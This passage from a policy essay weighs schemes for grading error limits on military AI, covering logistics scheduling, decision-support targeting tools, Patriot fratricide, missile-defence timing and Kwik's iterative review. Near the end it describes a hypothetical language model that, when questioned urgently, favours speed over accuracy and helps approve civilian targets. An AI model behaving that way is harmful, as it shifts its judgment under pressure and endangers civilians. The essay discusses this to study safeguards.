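One reply is to give linked systems the strictest tier that applies to any of them. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) does this for civilian AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence), on the grounds that a high-risk agent can easily pass its effects on to a low-risk one. But in an army that connects everything to Maven, this rule would put every system, from the pump forecast to the target list, in the same tier.

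Checking data when they move from a looser tier to a stricter one would probably work better. Suppose a supply database lists 10,000 buildings, 2% of them wrongly, and the targeting staff want to use 200 of them. They could check those 200 entries against recent images and expect to find about four mistakes. The other 9,800 could stay under the looser rule. Someone would have to record where each entry goes, and the check would not find a clinic that was missing from the database.

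### Does shared mathematics undermine the tiers?

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that scheduling ammunition deliveries and scheduling air strikes are mathematically the same problem. In both cases, software assigns a limited number of vehicles to destinations. In a simplified version, *x*ᵢⱼ is 1 if vehicle *i* goes to destination *j* and 0 if it doesn't, *c*ᵢⱼ is the cost of that trip, *w*ⱼ is the load that the destination needs, and *K*ᵢ is the most the vehicle can carry. The software then looks for the plan that

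- minimises the total cost, Σ *c*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢⱼ;
- sends exactly one vehicle to each destination, so Σᵢ *x*ᵢⱼ = 1 for every *j*;
- overloads no vehicle, so Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*x*ᵢⱼ ≤ *K*ᵢ for every *i*.

The load could be shells for a friendly battery or bombs for an enemy headquarters, and the calculation would be the same.

This is a strong argument against basing tiers on technique alone, because the same algorithm would then face the same limit in both uses. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, 2025) draws a line partly by technique, proposing separate rules for autonomous weapons that use modern AI for targeting or battlefield decisions. Technique does affect how a system fails. ARI notes that engineers can trace the if-then rules in older systems such as Patriot, whereas a trained model can fail without warning in new surroundings.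 For example, Maven's image recognition was trained on pictures of Afghanistan and was of little use for tracking refugees in Ukraine until developers added local images. But a line based only on technique would have put Patriot, which shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, under the more lenient rules.

It makes some sense to set different error limits for logistics, command and targeting, since delivering shells to a battery and dropping bombs on a building have very different effects. But targeting itself includes steps with very different risks. A scheduling error may bring a bomber to the right target an hour late, whereas an image recognition error may send it to a block of flats. A single strict limit for all of targeting would be stricter than scheduling needs.

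Scheduling shells and bombers relies on shared mathematics, so an army could test just once that the scheduler never overloads a vehicle or sends it to two places at the same time. It could then set separate limits for late shells and late bombers, but it would still need to test the data for each use.

### Choosing a convenient label

People who want to avoid a strict tier have a reason to understate what their software does. Rosen and Anderson-Samways object in *AI Decision Support Systems* that target-recommendation tools fall outside Directive 3000.09 because they are labeled "decision support" and so presumed to preserve human judgment.

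In one example, a system gives analysts a ranked list of targets, with confidence levels and estimates of civilian harm. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for options that use only aircraft already in the area, and the system proposes a weapon with a larger blast. A person still authorises the attack, but the software has proposed the target and the weapon and estimated the civilian harm.

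Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose extending the directive to such tools, naming one person as accountable for each engagement, and requiring the same kind of legal review as for a weapon. This would close the current gap, but a supplier could still avoid the rules by calling its next product a mapping tool.

An army could make relabelling less useful by classifying software according to what people do with its outputs. For example, if an auditor traced 200 outputs of a tool sold for intelligence analysis and found that 30 had ended up in target files, the tool would have to meet the limit for targeting. A uniform limit would remove the incentive to choose a lower tier, but it would leave an incentive to claim that the product isn't AI.

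### Can a plan do more harm than a strike?

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's examples of commanders' mistakes include Napoleon's invasion of Russia, Churchill's Gallipoli campaign, the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and the 2015 US air strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The embassy bombing killed three people and the Kunduz strike killed 42, while the fighting at Gallipoli killed more than 100,000. Rules that always set looser limits on AI error in planning than in targeting would therefore apply the looser limits to some of the gravest decisions in war.

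That is a good argument against ranking the three functions in a fixed order, but it supports setting limits according to each decision's consequences. It is harder to say what a strict limit on a campaign plan would mean, since nobody can measure the error rate of invasion plans. An army could still require a second staff to plan without the software, or keep a record of the options the software rejected.

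Another precaution is to favor plans that commit forces in stages. A general who lands one brigade and keeps two in reserve can stop if the forecast of enemy strength was wrong. But moving in stages can also give the enemy time to prepare. At Gallipoli, the Allies began with naval attacks and landed troops weeks later, by which time the Ottoman army had reinforced the peninsula.

### When a strict limit costs lives

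A strict limit does harm if it rejects software that makes fewer mistakes than the people it would replace. Supporters of stricter limits for graver decisions can answer this objection by comparing the software with what would be used instead, as Britain's JSP 936 allows, and by permitting waivers. They find it harder to answer the objection that an enemy could act faster because its software faces no such limit.

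ARI has proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon can kill. Commanders could waive the rule when the mission required it, and defensive systems that must act without delay would be exempt. ARI bases the figure on research, some of it on drivers in automated cars, which suggests that people need about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven.

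The exemption is necessary. Suppose a missile flying at 900 metres a second appears 27 kilometres from a ship, 30 seconds before impact. One five-second pause would use a sixth of that time. If ten missiles appeared at once and an officer had to consider them one after another, the pauses alone would take 50 seconds, and some missiles would hit before the officer had considered them.

Five seconds is far too short for a planned strike on a building, and fast enemy software doesn't make the building harder to find the next day. The argument from speed therefore favors different rules for different situations, which is what supporters of grading want. Such rules are hardest to apply to cases such as a mobile launcher that may fire at a town in ten minutes. Civilians could die during a delay, so the threshold formula would allow a strike on weaker evidence than it would require for an empty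 launcher in a depot.

Extra time doesn't guarantee a better decision either. ARI says the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had less than ten seconds, but the British inquiry put the time at about a minute. If the inquiry was right, the crew had around 12 times ARI's minimum and still fired, because they had almost no way to check what the computer showed them.

A new safeguard can also fail in a way its designers didn't expect. After the Tornado was shot down, the Army had Patriot batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that firing would take a deliberate extra step. Before the second fatal shootdown, an officer ordered launchers made ready, apparently only as a preparation. According to ARI, that order caused the system to fire automatically, and the officer either didn't know it would or had forgotten.

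### Decisions that no accuracy would justify delegating

Some critics think it is wrong to start by grading error limits. Article 36 (2019), a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, wants to ban certain autonomous weapons, including those that use sensors to apply force to people. It would allow others, with constraints to preserve meaningful human control. It wants the bans partly because of the risk of hitting the wrong people, but it also has moral objections.

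Better software could weaken the first reason, but it would not address the common moral objection that a machine should not kill a person because he matches a pattern in sensor data. Someone who holds that view would reject the weapon even if it never misidentified anyone.

Banning autonomous weapons could lead to more deaths if they make fewer mistakes than soldiers. Suppose soldiers choose the wrong person in 4% of 1,000 attacks and a machine would do so in 2%. Banning the machine would mean 20 more wrong attacks. A defender of the ban can reply that nobody could trust the 2% figure in a new war, or that cheap autonomous weapons would lead to far more attacks. Both replies are plausible, but they are about consequences. Someone who objects to the machine on principle has to accept the 20 extra wrong attacks, just as people who oppose torture on principle accept that torture might occasionally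 have saved someone.

A state can ban some uses and set graded limits for the rest without first settling this disagreement. The US Senate's draft bill, for example, would forbid AI to decide on nuclear launches. But officials may then treat everything outside the ban as safe.

### Five ways to draw the tiers

Four cases show how much the choice of scheme matters. The first is a forecast of how many pumps a brigade will need next month. The second is a plan that divides 100 units of blood between two field hospitals before an attack. The third is a ranked list of 50 buildings to strike the next day. The fourth is a ship's defence system that fires at incoming missiles by itself while the crew supervise.

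| Basis for the tiers | Pump forecast | Blood plan | Target list | Ship's defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Loose | Loose | Strict | Strict |
| Severity and likelihood | Loose | Strict | Strict | Strict |
| Reversibility | Loose | Depends on the distance between hospitals | Strict before the strike | Strict, but unclear which error to avoid |
| AI's role and time available | Not covered | Not covered | AI recommends; there is time to check | AI acts; there are only seconds |
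| Fixed prohibitions | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if people decide | Allowed against missiles |

The simplest approach is to set limits by what the AI is used for. The philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo has sorted defence AI into support uses, hostile uses without physical force (such as offensive cyber operations), and hostile uses with force. She drew up these groups to discuss ethics. If an army used them to set error limits, the blood plan would get the same loose limit as the pump forecast, because logistics and operational planning are both support uses. But if the plan left one hospital 20 units short, the shortfall could be all the blood that two badly wounded soldiers need.

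Severity and likelihood, the basis of MIL-STD-882E and JSP 936, would correctly distinguish the blood from the pumps. But someone has to combine several ratings into one, and an average can hide the rating that matters. The ARC framework scores an AI agent on 12 kinds of risk. An agent with eleven scores of 1 and one of 3 would average only 1.17, so the framework prevents the average from masking a single high score. A military version should do the same for software that is cheap, well tested and easy to use but could kill a patient.

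*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026), which deals with civilian agencies, would also consider how reversible an error is. This makes the answer for the blood more precise. A driver can correct a bad plan before anyone dies if the hospitals are 20 minutes apart by a safe road, but the same plan needs a much stricter limit if they are 200 kilometres apart. Staff can remove a building from the target list until the weapon is beyond recall, so the time to check is before then. Reversibility is less useful for the ship, because firing a missile and taking a hit are both irreversible.

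The Cove's matrix classifies AI uses by targeting phase, speed and the AI's role. The target list falls under target development, at deliberate speed, with the AI making recommendations. The ship's system falls under engagement, at time-sensitive speed, with the AI carrying out its own recommendation. The matrix doesn't yet have procedures for these combinations, so it can't be used to determine which case should have the stricter limit.

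The matrix covers only targeting, so it leaves out the pumps and the blood. But two of its three dimensions, the AI's role and the time available, would also work for logistics. A blood plan that officers review the day before is quite different in both respects from software that redirects a helicopter in flight.

A fixed prohibition would probably leave all four cases legal, though two are borderline. Article 36's proposed ban concerns weapons that apply force to people, so it might not cover software that only ranks people for someone else to attack. It is also unclear whether the ban should cover a ship's system that fires at a crewed aircraft.

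Most of the schemes put both the target list and the ship in a strict tier, but strictness has to mean something different for each. For the target list, it means requiring strong evidence before striking a building. The ship's crew may have to fire on weak evidence, so strictness there mostly means testing the system thoroughly beforehand, keeping it in manual mode near civil air routes, and making sure the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft works. A tier defined only by a maximum error rate would miss this difference.

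Combining the schemes would handle the four cases better than using any one alone. Severity could determine how much evidence an army needs before it uses the software, while the time available and the chance of undoing an error could determine when people check its outputs. The army would count human review as a safeguard only if it had measured how many errors reviewers catch. This takes more work and leaves more room for argument than a list of functions, so specialists should apply the combined scheme before an operation instead of leaving it to an officer who has ninety seconds to decide.

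### Failures that nobody foresaw

All these schemes depend on knowing what might go wrong, but often nobody knows. *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Kwik, 2025) describes two hypothetical failures that careful testing missed.

In the first case, autonomous drones kill several civilians during a month-long operation. Testers had included the region's traditional clothing, but the drones misread one pattern from a particular angle. In the second case, officers use a language model to help analyse targets. Under pressure, they phrase their questions urgently, and the model responds by favouring speed over accuracy. After a month, an outside organisation reports that many of the approved targets were civilians.

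Rules that require a new review after a change would not have helped, because the software and its surroundings had stayed the same and people had only learned something new about the software. Directive 3000.09 also ties new reviews to changes. The Cove suggests that Australia set a trigger for reviewing decision support systems again while they are in service, but the triggers it describes are updates, retraining and replacement of the model. A new discovery about an unchanged model might not prompt a review under either approach.

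Kwik proposes a response at two levels. The first, Iterative Review, makes legal approval provisional. Reviewers keep collecting information after the system enters service and revise their decision if they learn of a problem. They might keep the drones out of regions where people wear such clothing. They would probably withdraw approval from the language model, because a system that reacts to urgency might also react to anger or desperation.

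A formal review could easily take longer than the month in which these deaths occurred, so the second level, Iterative Assessment in Deployment, is for commanders in the field. They look for civilian harm after attacks, share reports with their superiors and other units, and change how they use the system without waiting for a full explanation.

Sharing reports makes repeated errors much easier to notice. Suppose ten platoons each use the drones 20 times, and 2% of uses end in a misidentification. A single platoon has only about a 6% chance of seeing two or more mistakes, and its commander may dismiss one as bad luck. Together, the ten platoons have a 91% chance of seeing at least two. This assumes that somebody recognises the mistakes, which is doubtful. Kwik cites research finding that US assessments after strikes often rely on incomplete data and rarely consider harm to civilians.

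Once commanders see a pattern, Kwik would let them stop using the drones, use them only after surveillance had found no local civilians in the area, or use them only to defend against enemy counterattacks where no such civilians were present. Kwik would not let them keep using the drones whenever nobody in distinctive clothing was visible. The reports would show only that the drones misidentified local civilians, and it would still be a guess that the clothing was the cause. Until there is better evidence, commanders should act on the broadest plausible explanation.

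The scheme can't prevent the first deaths, and Kwik presents it as good practice rather than a legal duty. Tracking civilian harm after every attack also takes surveillance aircraft and analysts away from other work, and reporting requires staff and communications.

Grading could help here by deciding how much evidence an army needs before it acts. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* recommends fixing such triggers in advance, so that certain patterns of incidents automatically lead to closer oversight or suspension. In the four cases, the triggers might be:

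- **Pump forecast:** after three months of shortages, planners order extra pumps while developers retrain the model.
- **Blood plan:** after one unexplained shortage, staff hold 20 units in reserve between the hospitals and check each new plan by hand.
- **Target list:** after one strike on civilians that nobody can explain, the headquarters stops using the list until investigators find the cause.
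- **Ship's defence:** after one misidentified aircraft, the captain requires a second source of identification, except when the ship is under attack.

The ship's missile defence gets a milder response than the headquarters' target list, although an error in either could kill many people. The ship's crew may not survive the next attack if they switch the defence off, whereas the headquarters can usually strike a day later if it stops using the list.
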